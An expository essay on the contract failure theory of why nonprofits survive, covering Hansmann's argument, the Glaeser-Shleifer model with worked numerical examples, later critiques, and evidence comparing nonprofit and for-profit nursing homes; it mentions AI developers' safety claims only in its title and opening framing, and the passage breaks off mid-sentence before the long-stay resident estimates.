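# Contract failure and the survival of nonprofit firms, with its application to AI developers

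## Why nonprofits survive when profit seekers should outcompete them

Contract failure is a theory in law and economics about why nonprofits exist. According to the theory, they arise where people who pay for a service cannot tell what they are getting or cannot enforce the seller's promises, because a legal ban on paying out profits makes a seller easier to trust. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann named the theory and gave it its standard form in a 1980 article, *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. Shaviro, in *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status*, calls it the best-known account of why organizations choose the nonprofit form. The reasoning is relevant to any seller whose promises outsiders cannot check, including AI developers that make claims about the safety of their systems.

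The theory explains why nonprofits survive even though economists usually expect competition to remove firms that do not maximize profit. A firm that spends more than it must has less money to expand with, and a leaner rival can undercut it. Nobody at the top of a nonprofit gets richer when costs fall, so one would expect nonprofits to lose ground wherever profit seekers are free to enter. Yet nonprofits employed 10.2 percent of the American private workforce in 2016, according to government figures that the economist Maitreesh Ghatak cites in his chapter of Powell and Bromley, *The Nonprofit Sector* (2020). They survive in other countries too. Karen Eggleston, a health economist at Stanford, finds that the nonprofit share of hospital beds in rich countries ranges from negligible in Britain, Canada and Chile to dominant in the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States.

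Nonprofits cluster in a few services. Hansmann's *The Changing Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise* (1996) collected the American market shares below, which are now more than thirty years old. The last column gives the nonprofit share excluding government providers, since the puzzle concerns competition between private firms.

| Service (what the figures count, and when) | Public | Nonprofit | For-profit | Nonprofit share of private provision |
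|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals (short-term beds, 1992) | 24% | 64% | 12% | 84% |
| Nursing homes (residents, 1985) | 8% | 23% | 69% | 25% |
| Day care centers (spaces, 1990) | 7% | 56% | 37% | 60% |
| Primary and secondary schools (enrollment, 1990) | 89% | 10% | 1% | about 90% |
| Colleges and universities (enrollment, 1990) | 78% | 20% | 2% | about 90% |

Hansmann guessed the for-profit figure for schools from Californian data, because nobody counted for-profit schools nationally. Even among nursing homes, where profit seekers clearly lead, the nonprofit share rose from 18 percent in 1971 to 23 percent in 1985, while the industry nearly doubled in size.

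### Paying for what one cannot check

Hansmann (1981) restated his argument in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law*, starting with a hypothetical profit-seeking version of CARE, the international aid organization. For ten dollars, the firm offers to ship a hundred pounds of dried milk to children in Africa. The donor is buying milk much as a shopper does, except that it goes to children the donor never meets. If the firm shipped fifty pounds, or none, no complaint would reach the donor, and the owners could keep the money they saved. A written contract helps little, because the donor has no simple way to find out that the firm broke it.

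Now suppose the law forbids the people who run the firm to take any of its profit. Shipping less milk still saves money, but the managers may spend that money only on the organization's purposes, so they have less to gain from cheating. A donor who understands this will give to the nonprofit even if a profit-seeking rival is better run and promises more milk for the same ten dollars, because the donor has no reason to believe the rival. A nonprofit can therefore keep a market to itself even though it has weak incentives to economize.

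Listener-supported radio raises a slightly different problem. A donor can hear that the station is on the air but cannot tell whether a particular gift paid for additional broadcasting, or whether the station would have produced the same programs anyway and somebody pocketed the money. Donors to medical research charities and environmental groups have the same difficulty.

Hansmann's nursing home differs from both because the person who receives the service may also be the one paying for it. A resident may be too ill or frail to judge the care she receives every day. She may also see that it is bad but be able to do little about it, since moving is hard and a lawsuit would require evidence she cannot easily gather. Economists call quality unverifiable when a buyer cannot observe it or cannot prove it to a court, and both can apply to her. The owner of a for-profit home can keep the savings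 from cutting night staff, but the manager of a nonprofit home cannot lawfully take them and so has less reason to make the cuts.

In all these cases, ordinary contracts do not give buyers adequate means of policing the seller. Hansmann called this contract failure. A nonprofit's charter serves as a second, broader contract that commits all of the organization's income to the service. Hansmann argued that this charter exists for the benefit of the nonprofit's patrons, his word for both donors and customers, whereas a business corporation's charter mainly protects shareholders against managers. He thought that lawmakers who copied business law into nonprofit law had overlooked this difference.

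### What the law forbids and what it allows

The theory centers on the nondistribution constraint, a legal rule that prohibits a nonprofit from distributing its net earnings to the people who control it, such as directors, officers or members. Despite the name, a nonprofit may earn a surplus. A nonprofit hospital may take in more than it spends every year, as long as it keeps the money and uses it for the hospital's purposes.

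A nonprofit may pay salaries to staff, interest to lenders, and reasonable compensation to directors for their work. It cannot issue ordinary shares, which would give their holders both votes and a claim on profits. *The economics of nonprofit organizations* (Hansmann, 2010) concludes that the law in effect bars nonprofits from having owners, because the people who control a nonprofit may not also have a right to whatever is left after expenses.

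The allowance for "reasonable compensation" is an obvious weakness in the constraint, because a manager who cannot take a dividend can still ask for a higher salary, a larger office or a bigger travel budget. Ghatak points out that a dollar of surplus diverted into perks is worth less to the manager than a dollar in cash. The constraint therefore reduces the temptation to skimp but does not remove it. Later economists built formal models on that observation.

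### When buyers learn about quality

How much protection buyers need depends on when, if ever, they can judge the quality of what they bought. They can judge some goods before buying, as when a shopper sits in a chair and looks at the joints. They can judge others, such as restaurant meals, only by using them, and economists call these experience goods. A bad restaurant can cheat a customer once, but that customer will probably not return. With credence goods, such as medical treatment, buyers cannot judge the quality even afterwards. A patient who recovers does not know whether the treatment worked or the illness passed by itself, and a patient's death does not necessarily mean the doctor was bad.

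Contract failure is most severe for credence goods. It can extend to experience goods when the customer buys only once or finds it hard to switch providers. Many services have features of both. A nursing home resident can judge the food and the manners of the staff, but probably not whether she is on the right dose of a drug.

But hidden quality alone does not produce nonprofits. Ghatak lists plumbing and car repair with health care and child care as services where buyers may be unable to judge quality, yet profit-seeking firms do nearly all the plumbing and car repair. He accepts that a conflict between cost and hidden quality is neither necessary nor sufficient for nonprofits to emerge. Lawyers and accountants mostly work in partnerships that share profits, even though their clients often cannot evaluate their advice.

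Arrow connected nonprofits with trust before Hansmann did. In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), he observed that patients cannot test medical care before consuming it, know far less than their physicians, and have too few severe illnesses to learn from experience. He also noted that profit-making hospitals held only about 3 percent of American beds in 1958, against 30 percent for private nonprofits, with governments holding the rest. This struck him as odd, since a hospital's services are not so different from a hotel's. He suggested that subsidies might make nonprofit hospitals cheaper for patients, or that profit-making in medicine might arouse suspicion among patients and the doctors who refer them. Later in the article he leaned toward the second explanation, writing, "The very word, 'profit,' is a signal that denies the trust relations."

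A decade later the economists Richard Nelson and Michael Krashinsky applied similar reasoning to day care. Parents find it hard to judge what happens at a center after they leave, so they may look for a provider with less reason to exploit them. Nelson and Krashinsky suggested that this demand could explain why nonprofit centers were so common. Hansmann tied the suspicion of profit that these writers had described in two industries to a specific legal rule, which let him extend the argument to charities, broadcasters and research foundations.

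### Donors and customers

Hansmann divided nonprofits by where their money comes from. Donative nonprofits, such as the Red Cross, get most of their income from gifts. Commercial nonprofits get most of theirs from sales. These include most nonprofit hospitals, nursing homes and day care centers, as well as Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*. A university funded by both tuition and alumni gifts belongs partly to each group.

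The theory fits donative nonprofits well. Profit-seeking relief charities are almost unheard of, as one would expect if donors could not trust them. Commercial nonprofits are harder to explain, because they operate beside for-profit firms that sell similar services to similar customers. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, in the *Michigan Law Review*, rejected Hansmann's account of commercial nonprofits entirely, arguing that contract failure is a problem for donors and that nonprofits structured to satisfy their customers solve a different problem.

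By 1996 Hansmann partly agreed with the critics. He still thought contract failure explained donative nonprofits and the origin of nonprofits in most of the industries where they are found. But he now doubted that commercial nonprofits in health, education and care gave customers significantly better quality than for-profit firms at similar prices. His one clear example of commercial nonprofits arising to protect customers was the savings bank of the early nineteenth century. Present-day commercial nonprofits might be left over from a time when they relied on donations, or might owe their position to tax exemptions and favorable regulation.

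In Hansmann's own table, the nonprofit share was more than twice as large in day care as in nursing homes, which counts against the contract failure theory. Families can presumably watch over a small child's day care more closely than a parent's nursing home, so contract failure ought to be milder in day care and nonprofits scarcer. Hansmann's explanation was that the nonprofit form changes little about how the owner-manager of a small center gets paid, while it may bring tax advantages and a better image. That may well be right, but then the high share in day care doesn't measure parents' need for protection.

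### What the nonprofit form costs

Hansmann recognized that the nonprofit form has disadvantages. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, so it has to finance new buildings and equipment from gifts, loans and its own past surpluses. Its managers also gain less from cutting costs, responding to customers or opening a new site when demand grows. In the 1981 article he concluded that nonprofits clearly have a net advantage only where contract failure is relatively severe. The extra amount buyers will pay or give for greater trust has to exceed the costs the form adds. This would explain why plumbers usually work for profit. A bad repair is usually cheap enough, and a plumber's reputation usually informative enough, that customers would not pay much extra for a nonprofit plumber.

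The evidence that nonprofits grow slowly is stronger than the evidence that they are wasteful. When Hansmann reviewed the research in 1996, studies had not clearly shown that commercial nonprofits in these services controlled costs worse than for-profit firms. He thought this unsurprising, since many for-profit companies also have salaried managers with no large claim on the profits. But for-profits did grow faster among health maintenance organizations, which provide medical care for a fixed prepaid fee. These organizations began almost entirely as nonprofits, with federal incentives that favored the form. Once they were better established and the law had become neutral, investors entered the field, and the for-profit share of members rose from 12 percent in 1981 to 52 percent in 1993.

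A nonprofit that already has buildings and savings can last a long time without any trust advantage. Hansmann illustrates this with two hospitals in one town, each with $100 million in assets and taxed at 50 percent. The investor-owned hospital earns $15 million before tax and $7.5 million after, a 7.5 percent return that is just enough to keep its investors from moving their money elsewhere. The nonprofit is less efficient and earns $6 million before tax and $3 million after, a 3 percent return. Investors would close or sell a hospital with that return, but the nonprofit has no investors. It can spend its $3 million on new beds, grow by up to 3 percent a year, and may eventually drive out the more efficient hospital.

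So a large market share does not by itself show that customers value the nonprofit form. But the example takes the first $100 million as given. Someone had to provide that money with no prospect of sharing in the profits. For most older hospitals this was a donor, so contract failure is again a possible explanation of how they began.

### What has to be true for trust to pay

Contract failure can keep a nonprofit in business against profit-seeking rivals only if four conditions hold. Buyers must be unable to judge quality, the nonprofit constraint must actually bind the people in charge, buyers must know which sellers are under it, and buyers must bear the harm when quality is low.

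Even when a service is complicated, the person who chooses it may be able to judge its quality. Hansmann came to think that hospitals were an example. Patients know little, but their doctors, who are expert buyers, choose and order hospital services for them. Large employers play a similar role when they choose health plans for their workers.

Whether the constraint binds depends partly on the nonprofit's size. In a small nonprofit day care center, most of the income goes to salaries, and the director can adjust her own salary each year to absorb whatever is left. She therefore has about as much to gain from understaffing as the owner of a for-profit center.

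Even a tightly binding constraint attracts no customers if they don't know about it. A parent who does not know that one child care center is nonprofit and the other is not will compare them on price, distance and first impressions. The nonprofit then bears the costs of its form without gaining any advantage in the market.

The condition that low quality harms the buyer is easy to overlook because it almost always holds in a nursing home, where the resident suffers from bad care. Donors meet it less directly. If a gift meant to buy milk for a child is misused, the child goes without milk and the donor loses what the gift was for. Low quality can also hurt people the buyer is not thinking about, which economists call an externality. Arrow used the example of immunization, where a person who goes without endangers others as well as himself. If a clinic secretly diluted its vaccines, patients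 would pay extra for one they could trust, but only to protect themselves and perhaps their families. The price would not reflect the risk to strangers, so a nonprofit clinic that gave full doses would earn nothing for protecting them.

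## How a limit on profit can make a promise of quality believable

A nonprofit manager has less to gain from bad service than an owner would, because she may not pocket the savings. But what she can gain may still be enough to tempt her, and a founder who wants to make money needs a reason to start a firm whose profits she may not take. *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) deals with both problems in one short model. Its founder can be entirely selfish and still choose the nonprofit form, because customers who expect her to behave well will pay her more.

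### The Glaeser-Shleifer model

At time zero a founder decides whether her firm will be for-profit or nonprofit. At time one she sells one unit of a service and collects the price, P. At time two she chooses the quality, q, and delivers. The order matters because she already has the money when she chooses the quality.

The buyer and the founder can write a contract about the price, but not about q. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that a court cannot verify quality, even if the buyer can see it. Buyers do understand the founder's incentives. They form an expectation of quality, q̂, and pay accordingly:

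P = z − m(q∗ − q̂)

Here q∗ is full quality, z is the price buyers would pay for it, and m is how much less they would pay for each unit by which they expect quality to fall below q∗.

Producing quality q costs c(q), and each additional unit of quality costs more than the last. If the founder delivers less than the full quality q∗, she also suffers a non-cash loss of b(q∗ − q), which may be guilt or damage to her reputation that doesn't appear in the accounts. This loss is the same whether she has chosen a for-profit or a nonprofit firm.

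The forms differ only in what happens to the surplus, P − c(q). A for-profit founder keeps it as cash. A nonprofit founder has to spend it on perks such as shorter workdays, free meals or a better office, and each dollar spent this way is worth only δ dollars to her, where δ < 1. Perks are worth less to her than cash because she could use cash to buy most of them, or something else she wanted more.

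A for-profit founder therefore maximizes P − c(q) − b(q∗ − q), and a nonprofit founder maximizes δ[P − c(q)] − b(q∗ − q). By time two neither can change P. The for-profit founder lowers quality until the money saved by the last cut equals the burden on her conscience, at c′(q_f) = b. The nonprofit founder gets only δ of each dollar saved, so she stops sooner, at c′(q_n) = b/δ, and q_n is higher than q_f. If perks are worth half of cash, so δ = 1/2, she refuses any cut that saves less than twice the burden on her conscience. Both results depend on b, since a founder with no conscience and no good name to lose would cut quality as far as possible in either form.

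At time zero the founder looks ahead to all this. As a nonprofit she can charge more, because buyers expect better quality, but she will have to take her surplus in perks. She chooses the nonprofit form if

(b + m)(q_n − q_f) − [c(q_n) − c(q_f)] > (1 − δ)[z − m(q∗ − q_n) − c(q_n)]

The left side is what a for-profit founder would gain if she could somehow bind herself to the higher quality: a better price and an easier conscience, minus the extra cost of production. The right side is the value she loses by taking the surplus in perks. It follows that founders choose the nonprofit form when m is above some cutoff, that is, when buyers care enough about the quality they cannot enforce. (The published proposition states this the wrong way round, but the proof and the discussion both have it right.)

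### A numerical example

Suppose an honest service costs 60 to provide and is worth 100 to the buyer. The founder can save 20 by cutting corners where the buyer can't see, but the buyer then loses 40. The founder also loses the equivalent of 12 in conscience or reputation by cutting corners. A nonprofit founder values surplus at half its cash value.

| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's gain from cutting corners | 20 | 10 |
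| Her cost in conscience or reputation | 12 | 12 |
| What she does | Cuts corners | Serves honestly |
| What buyers pay | 60 | 100 |
| Cost of the service | 40 | 60 |
| Surplus | 20 | 40 |
| What the founder nets | 20 − 12 = 8 | half of 40 = 20 |

Buyers pay the for-profit firm 60 because they expect it to cut corners, and they get what they paid for. The founder loses, because she would net 40 if she could serve honestly and be believed. But once she has the buyer's 100, she does better by breaking her promise, and buyers know it. The nonprofit form makes the promise believable because she no longer gains from breaking it. She gives up half the value of her surplus but still ends up with more than twice what she would get from the for-profit firm.

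A nonprofit can also survive a good deal of inefficiency. If being a nonprofit adds 24 to the cost of the service, the surplus drops to 16 and the founder nets 8, the same as she would for profit. With any smaller extra cost, she is still better off as a nonprofit. So a firm that spends 80 instead of 60, a third more than it needs to, can compete with a leaner rival as long as buyers trust it and distrust the rival.

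The result is more sensitive to the value of perks. If perks are worth more than 60 percent of cash, the nonprofit founder will cut corners because she gains more than 12 by doing so. Buyers will then pay her only 60, so she gains nothing from accepting the constraint. If perks are worth less than 20 percent of cash, a surplus of 40 is worth less than 8 to her, and she would rather run an ordinary business. The constraint has to bind, but not so tightly that no selfish person would accept it. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that this is why many nonprofits have boards made up of donors, who have no interest in paying for a director's comforts, and why religious bodies that restrict consumption run so many schools and hospitals. In this example, buyers can't trust a founder who values a dollar of perks at 70 cents, but they can if a strict board reduces that value to 50 cents.

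The founder's conscience must also be moderately strong for the nonprofit form to be useful. If cutting corners would bother her less than losing 10, she does it in either form. If it would bother her more than losing 20, she is honest in either form and should choose the for-profit one, which would net her 40. Glaeser and Shleifer make the same point about Mother Teresa, who could presumably have run a for-profit firm without anyone doubting her care for the poor.

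The model also implies that nonprofits should be found in industries where profits are modest and cutting corners does buyers a lot of harm. High profits favor the for-profit form because a nonprofit would have more surplus to waste on perks. If buyers valued the service at 24 more, whatever its quality, both founders would net 32, and at any higher value the for-profit founder would do better. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. If cutting corners cost the buyer 20 instead of 40, a for-profit founder could charge 80, cut corners and net 28, compared with the nonprofit founder's 20. She would do this even though cutting corners saves 20 and costs her and the buyer a total of 32. The nonprofit founder does better only when the harm to the buyer exceeds 28.

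### Why the promise weakens when money is short

In the example, every dollar of perks is worth 50 cents to the manager. More realistically, the first office renovation is worth more to her than the fifth, and Glaeser and Shleifer assume this when they turn to donors. A gift to a for-profit firm makes the owner richer but leaves her gain from cutting quality about the same. A gift to a nonprofit pays for more perks, which makes each additional perk worth less to the manager, so she gains less from cutting quality. Donors who just want a better school or hospital should therefore prefer nonprofits, even if the gift is unrestricted and there is no tax relief.

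The same reasoning suggests that donors lose interest once a nonprofit has plenty of other income, because their money then has little effect on anyone's behavior. Glaeser and Shleifer mention Harvard and Yale, which relied mostly on state funds until the early nineteenth century and turned to private donors only after the states stopped funding them.

But a nonprofit close to bankruptcy needs its next dollar nearly as much as a for-profit firm does, so the temptation to skimp on quality returns. Warren's *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives* finds, across several lines of research, that nonprofits generally come to look more like for-profit firms as their finances get worse, though the details vary. The nonprofit form therefore offers buyers the least protection when the seller is in financial trouble.

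### Paying for proof instead

Glaeser and Shleifer assume that nobody can prove bad quality, though in practice somebody often could, at some cost. *The Economic Role of the Nonprofit Firm* (Easley and O'Hara, 1983) had earlier treated the choice between nonprofit and for-profit firms as a problem of contract design, and showed that a nonprofit can be the better arrangement if observing output is costly.

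Suppose that, in the example, an inspector could establish whether the service was honest, well enough for a court. A for-profit founder who paid for the inspection could sell at 100, spend 60 on the service, and net 40 minus the inspector's fee. She does better than the nonprofit whenever the fee is below 20. Inspecting diamonds seems to cost little enough for this to apply. The economist Sherwin Rosen asked Glaeser and Shleifer why diamond sellers are not nonprofits, and they answered that the Gemological Institute of America can certify the stones. The institute is itself a nonprofit, presumably so that buyers will trust it not to favor sellers.

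Buyers can also pay lawyers to write tighter contracts, which changes when nonprofits are most attractive. *Choosing Among Contractor Ownership Types with Endogenously Incomplete Contracts* models a buyer who hires an outside firm. If the gaps in the contract are fixed, nonprofits become more attractive the more harm an opportunistic contractor could do. If the buyer can pay to close the gaps, nonprofits are most attractive when the possible harm is moderate. This is probably because a buyer who faces severe harm will pay for a tighter contract instead of relying on soft incentives, meaning weak personal rewards for extra profit.

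### Informed buyers, uninformed buyers and impostors

Buyers also differ in how well they can judge quality. A nurse choosing a nursing home for her father will notice things that most families miss. *Consumer information and competition between nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes* (Hirth, 1999) models this difference with three kinds of seller: nonprofits, open for-profits, and "for-profits in disguise", which take nonprofit status only to exploit the trust that comes with it.

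Nonprofit homes are safer for families who cannot judge the quality of care. Families who can judge it do not need that protection, so they have no reason to pay for the nonprofit form's inefficiencies. When the uninformed families choose nonprofits, for-profit homes are left with customers who would notice bad care, which makes skimping unprofitable. Nonprofits can thus raise quality in for-profit homes too, and researchers have since looked for this spillover in real nursing homes.

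The sorting fails if there are too many impostors. Suppose a founder can turn 90 percent of a nonprofit's surplus into private gain, perhaps by renting it a building she owns. As long as buyers trust nonprofits and pay 100, she can cut corners, run a surplus of 60 and extract 54, which leaves her 42 after subtracting 12 for her guilty conscience. The honest nonprofit founder nets only 20, so impostors will keep coming unless the authorities catch them.

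Buyers who know that some nonprofits are fake, but not which ones, will pay for average quality. Once impostors make up 60 percent of nonprofits, the price falls to 76 and the honest founder nets 8. She could get the same from an openly for-profit firm, so she has no reason to remain a nonprofit. In Hirth's model, too, nonprofit status is a credible signal of quality only under certain conditions. A signal is an observable choice from which buyers infer something they cannot see, and it works only if it costs dishonest sellers more than honest ones. In the example, the founder who can take out 90 percent of the surplus gives up only 10 cents on the dollar by choosing nonprofit status, while the honest founder gives up 50.

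### Repeat customers

Most schools and nursing homes hope to stay in business, and a seller who cheats buyers now may lose customers later. *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form* (Vlassopoulos, 2009) extends the Glaeser-Shleifer model to a founder who sells repeatedly to buyers who know what she delivered before.

This undoes the nonprofit's advantage in the example. A for-profit founder whom buyers trust can charge 100 and net 40 in every period. If she cuts corners once, she saves 20 but suffers a guilt equivalent to losing 12, so she gains 8. Afterwards nobody believes her, and the best she can do is turn nonprofit and net 20 a period. Cheating therefore gains her 8 now and loses her 20 in every future period, so she stays honest as long as a dollar next period is worth more than about 29 cents to her today. Since she nets 40 a period as an honest for-profit and only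 20 as a nonprofit, she has no reason to choose the nonprofit form.

Vlassopoulos also concluded that, in general, patient founders choose profit and deliver high quality. Somewhat less patient founders can maintain high quality only as nonprofits, and only if they serve buyers who care a lot about it. But this middle group may be tiny. With the numbers in his diagram, it includes only founders who value a dollar next period at between 50 and about 51 cents today. He therefore thought that contract failure explains less than economists had supposed.

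His argument assumes that buyers learn the quality of what they bought. A family that never finds out whether the drug doses were right cannot punish a home for getting them wrong. Choi (2015), in *Nonprofit Status and Relational Sanctions*, examined an intermediate case, where buyers see the result but not the effort behind it. Whether a patient survives surgery, for example, depends on luck as well as on the surgeon's care. In Choi's model, a buyer who gets a bad result stays away for a while and then comes back. The boycott has to last long enough to make carelessness unprofitable, and careful sellers also suffer it when they are unlucky.

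A nonprofit founder gains less from being careless, so a shorter boycott by buyers is enough to keep her careful. She therefore loses fewer periods of trade, though she enjoys less of the surplus in each period. The limit on profit helps her only if perks become more wasteful as the surplus grows. If perks were always worth half as much to her as cash, the limit would halve both her gain from carelessness and the value of the trade she could lose, so the boycott would have to last as long as it would for a for-profit founder.

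A slight change to the base example shows how much the reliability of results matters. Suppose the founder is very patient and has no conscience, and the first 40 of nonprofit surplus buys perks worth 20 while the next 20 buys perks worth only 2. If careful work turns out badly 30 percent of the time and careless work 70 percent, the for-profit founder averages 25 a period and the nonprofit founder 18.5. If the figures are 40 and 60 percent, a bad result is such weak evidence of careless work that the boycott needed to discipline a for-profit firm wipes out its profit, while the nonprofit founder still averages 16. If results were perfectly reliable, there would be no boycotts, the for-profit founder would earn 40 and the nonprofit founder 20, and Choi agrees with Vlassopoulos that the founder should then choose the for-profit form.

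Choi also found that competition helps nonprofits, because a founder gives up less by renouncing profit when margins are thinner. In the one-sale example too, if competition forces every seller to leave the buyer a gain of 8, the for-profit founder nets nothing and the nonprofit founder nets 16.

Glaeser and Shleifer expect nonprofits to deliver better quality than for-profit firms. In Choi's model both deliver the same quality on average, because buyers stay away from each after a bad result just long enough to sustain that quality. A study that finds no difference therefore doesn't refute the theory, which makes it harder to test. Choi's model also implies that customers should return to a nonprofit sooner than to a for-profit firm after a bad result. But it requires customers to know the sellers' costs and temptations and to agree on how long to stay away, which Choi concedes may be a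 heavy burden.

### Whether nonprofit managers cheat too

All of these models assume that a limit on profit reduces cheating, or at least the effort needed to prevent it. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), in the *American Business Law Journal*, argues that it does neither. The article calls it a mistake to compare a nonprofit manager's gain from cheating with a for-profit manager's, because each does what is best for himself, and people want leisure as well as income. Bad service is cheaper and less work to provide, so both managers gain from it and both will cheat. Buyers can see prices but not quality, so the price falls until it covers only the worst quality, and both kinds of firm supply that.

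The article is right that a smaller gain is still a gain, and loose versions of the theory do overlook this. In the example, the nonprofit founder stays honest because her gain of 10 is below her cost of 12. If that cost were zero, she would cheat for 10 as readily as for 20. Glaeser and Shleifer avoid the mistake by comparing each founder's gain with her own cost. They also state the three assumptions on which their result depends: cheating hurts the buyer, brings in money, and has non-financial costs for the seller. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* denies the third assumption, holding that the non-financial effect of cheating is a benefit because it saves the seller effort.

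Even a small saving in effort can change the result of the example. If cutting corners also spares the nonprofit founder work that she values avoiding at 3, she gains 13 and loses 12, so she cheats. The margin is narrow only because of the numbers chosen, but the problem is general, because a limit on profit reduces the money a manager can gain by cutting corners but not the leisure.

So soft incentives protect buyers from greed better than from laziness. Many ways of cutting quality take work. The director of a nursing home who wants to run nights with fewer staff has to redraw the shifts, argue with the nurses and perhaps fire someone, and a nonprofit director has little reason to bother if she cannot keep the savings. Skipping the evening round takes no work, and she may be as likely to skip it as any owner. Soft incentives answer the critique somewhat better when quality can vary by degrees.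 As long as conscience outweighs the effort saved, the nonprofit founder picks a higher quality than the for-profit one, though she may fall well short of full quality. If the effort saved outweighs conscience, the critique is correct and both founders pick the lowest quality.

*Agents Without Principals* makes a related objection, that a nonprofit can become inefficient because it has no shareholders to answer to, and the waste may cost more than the profits it saves. In the example, this happens when the waste exceeds 24. But a wasteful nonprofit may still serve its customers honestly. The waste reduces what the founder gains from being trusted without giving anyone a reason to trust her less.

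The 2026 article has a second line of attack, which I find harder to answer on the theory's own terms.

According to this argument, nonprofit status cannot work as a signal, because an untrustworthy and inefficient provider would have made little profit anyway and so gives up even less than a good one by renouncing it. The example supports this when founders differ in conscience and buyers cannot tell them apart. The table compares the honest founder with two others, for whom the guilt of cutting corners is equivalent to a loss of only 5. One of the two is also inefficient, with costs 15 higher. Both cut corners whether the firm is nonprofit or for-profit.

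| Founder | Nets for profit | Nets as a nonprofit while buyers pay 100 | Gain from the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest as a nonprofit | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Unscrupulous, efficient | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| Unscrupulous, inefficient | 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

Inefficient cheats gain the most from nonprofit status. As cheats join, buyers lower what they will pay. Efficient cheats stop joining when half of all nonprofits are cheating, but inefficient ones keep joining even after the share passes 60 percent and the honest founders have left. Glaeser and Shleifer had found that high-cost producers tend to choose the nonprofit form. This is harmless in their model, where buyers know how much the founder cares about quality, but it does damage when buyers have to guess. The outcome then depends on how many inefficient and unscrupulous people want to run nursing homes, which a model cannot determine.

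The claim that both forms end up supplying only the lowest quality is much stronger, and some of the research that Warren reviews is hard to reconcile with it. Bubb and Kaufman compared credit cards from nonprofit credit unions with those from for-profit banks. The credit unions charged lower penalty fees and higher up-front prices, as one would expect of a lender that gains less from customers' mistakes. But credit unions belong to their members, so the customers' control may explain the difference just as well as the limit on profit. Horwitz found that nonprofit hospitals were more likely than for-profit hospitals to offer unprofitable services such as emergency psychiatric care, and less likely to offer profitable services such as open-heart surgery. Money does seem to influence nonprofit managers less. But anyone can see whether a hospital has a psychiatric emergency room, so this is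 weak evidence about the quality that patients cannot see.

*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* adds that trustworthiness alone would not explain why nonprofits exist, because someone must also want to supply them. In the Glaeser-Shleifer model, a founder who nets 20 instead of 8 has a selfish reason to do so. But a business with a social purpose may not need a limit on profit. *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (2026) points to Compartamos and BancoSol, for-profit lenders that did much to widen access to capital in developing countries. In the example, a founder whose conscience would cost her more than 20 if she broke her promise of quality does not need a nonprofit charter, provided her customers know that about her.

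## Quality of care in nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes

If a limit on profit makes sellers more honest, nonprofit nursing homes should give better care than for-profit ones, especially in ways families cannot check. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Comondore and colleagues pooled 82 studies comparing the two, published between 1962 and 2003. Ronald, McGregor and colleagues (2016) report in *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* that every statistically significant measure of quality favored nonprofits in 40 of these studies and for-profits in only three. The other 39 had mixed results or found no significant differences.

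Comondore and colleagues also calculated a combined effect, expressed as a ratio, for each of four measures. A ratio of 1 would mean that nonprofit and for-profit homes did equally well.

| Measure | Nonprofit homes relative to for-profit homes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More or better-qualified staff | 1.11 | 1.07 to 1.14 |
| Pressure ulcers | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Use of physical restraints | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.05 |
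| Violations found by inspectors | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.04 |

All four ratios favor nonprofits, but the confidence intervals for the last two include 1, so they are compatible with no difference. The effects are also modest. Comondore and colleagues estimated that the United States would have about 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if every home were nonprofit. This estimate assumes that ownership causes the difference.

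The clearest result is on staffing, and it is awkward for the theory. Contract failure predicts the widest gap between nonprofit and for-profit homes in the aspects of care that nobody can see, but Ben-Ner, Karaca-Mandic and Ren (2012), in *Ownership and Quality in Markets with Asymmetric Information*, classify nurses per resident as something even a weekend visitor can more or less see. Still, staff are a home's largest expense, so an owner who wants to save money will start there, and few visitors know how many nurses work overnight.

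The weak result on violations may be partly due to inspectors missing deficiencies. Ben-Ner and colleagues cite a federal audit of five large states, which found that state inspectors had missed serious deficiencies in 8 to 33 percent of the inspections that federal staff repeated. If state inspectors mostly miss deficiencies that are hard to see, counts of violations will understate the difference that the theory predicts.

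Ronald and colleagues also describe a study by O'Neill and colleagues, who sorted 952 for-profit homes in California into four groups by profit. Inspectors reported significantly more serious deficiencies in the most profitable group than in the other three, after adjustment for residents' health and the local market. Good care evidently costs money that owners could otherwise keep, as every model of contract failure assumes.

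### Whether nonprofit homes simply have different residents

Selection bias can distort comparisons of nonprofit and for-profit homes, because residents choose their homes and homes have some choice over whom they admit. Very frail people may prefer nonprofits because they have more to lose from bad care, and nonprofits may be more willing to admit them. Nonprofit residents would then do worse even if both kinds of home gave identical care, and a simple comparison would understate nonprofit quality. If nonprofits instead attract healthier people, the comparison would overstate it. Researchers can adjust for recorded ages and diagnoses but not for unrecorded frailty. In an editorial accompanying the meta-analysis, Konetzka pointed out that pooling studies does not remove a flaw they all share.

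Researchers can't realistically assign old people to nursing homes at random, so one team used geography instead in two studies of Americans who entered a nursing home between January 2004 and June 2005. *Effect of Nursing Home Ownership on the Quality of Post-Acute Care* (Grabowski, Feng and colleagues, 2013) covers patients who came for a short stay after hospital treatment. *Effect of nursing home ownership on hospitalization of long-stay residents* (Hirth, Grabowski and colleagues, 2013) covers 278,848 people who stayed for at least 90 days, in 13,874 homes.

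For each person, the team took the distance from her old address to the nearest nonprofit home and subtracted the distance to the nearest for-profit home. Families prefer a home close by, so this difference influences which kind they choose. Among long-stay residents, each additional kilometer of difference lowered the chance of entering a nonprofit by half a percentage point. But how far someone lived from a nonprofit should have little to do with how sick she is. Economists call such a variable an instrument, meaning that it shifts the choice of home and, ideally, affects health in no other way.

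A simplified calculation shows how the method works. Among long-stay residents, about 41 percent of those who lived relatively near a nonprofit home entered one, against 16 percent of those who lived farther away, a gap of 25 percentage points. If the nearer group's hospitalization rate were 1.25 percentage points lower, that difference would come entirely from the quarter of the group whose type of home depended on distance. The effect on those residents would therefore be about four times as large, or 5 points.

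The actual estimates for long-stay residents were close to this:

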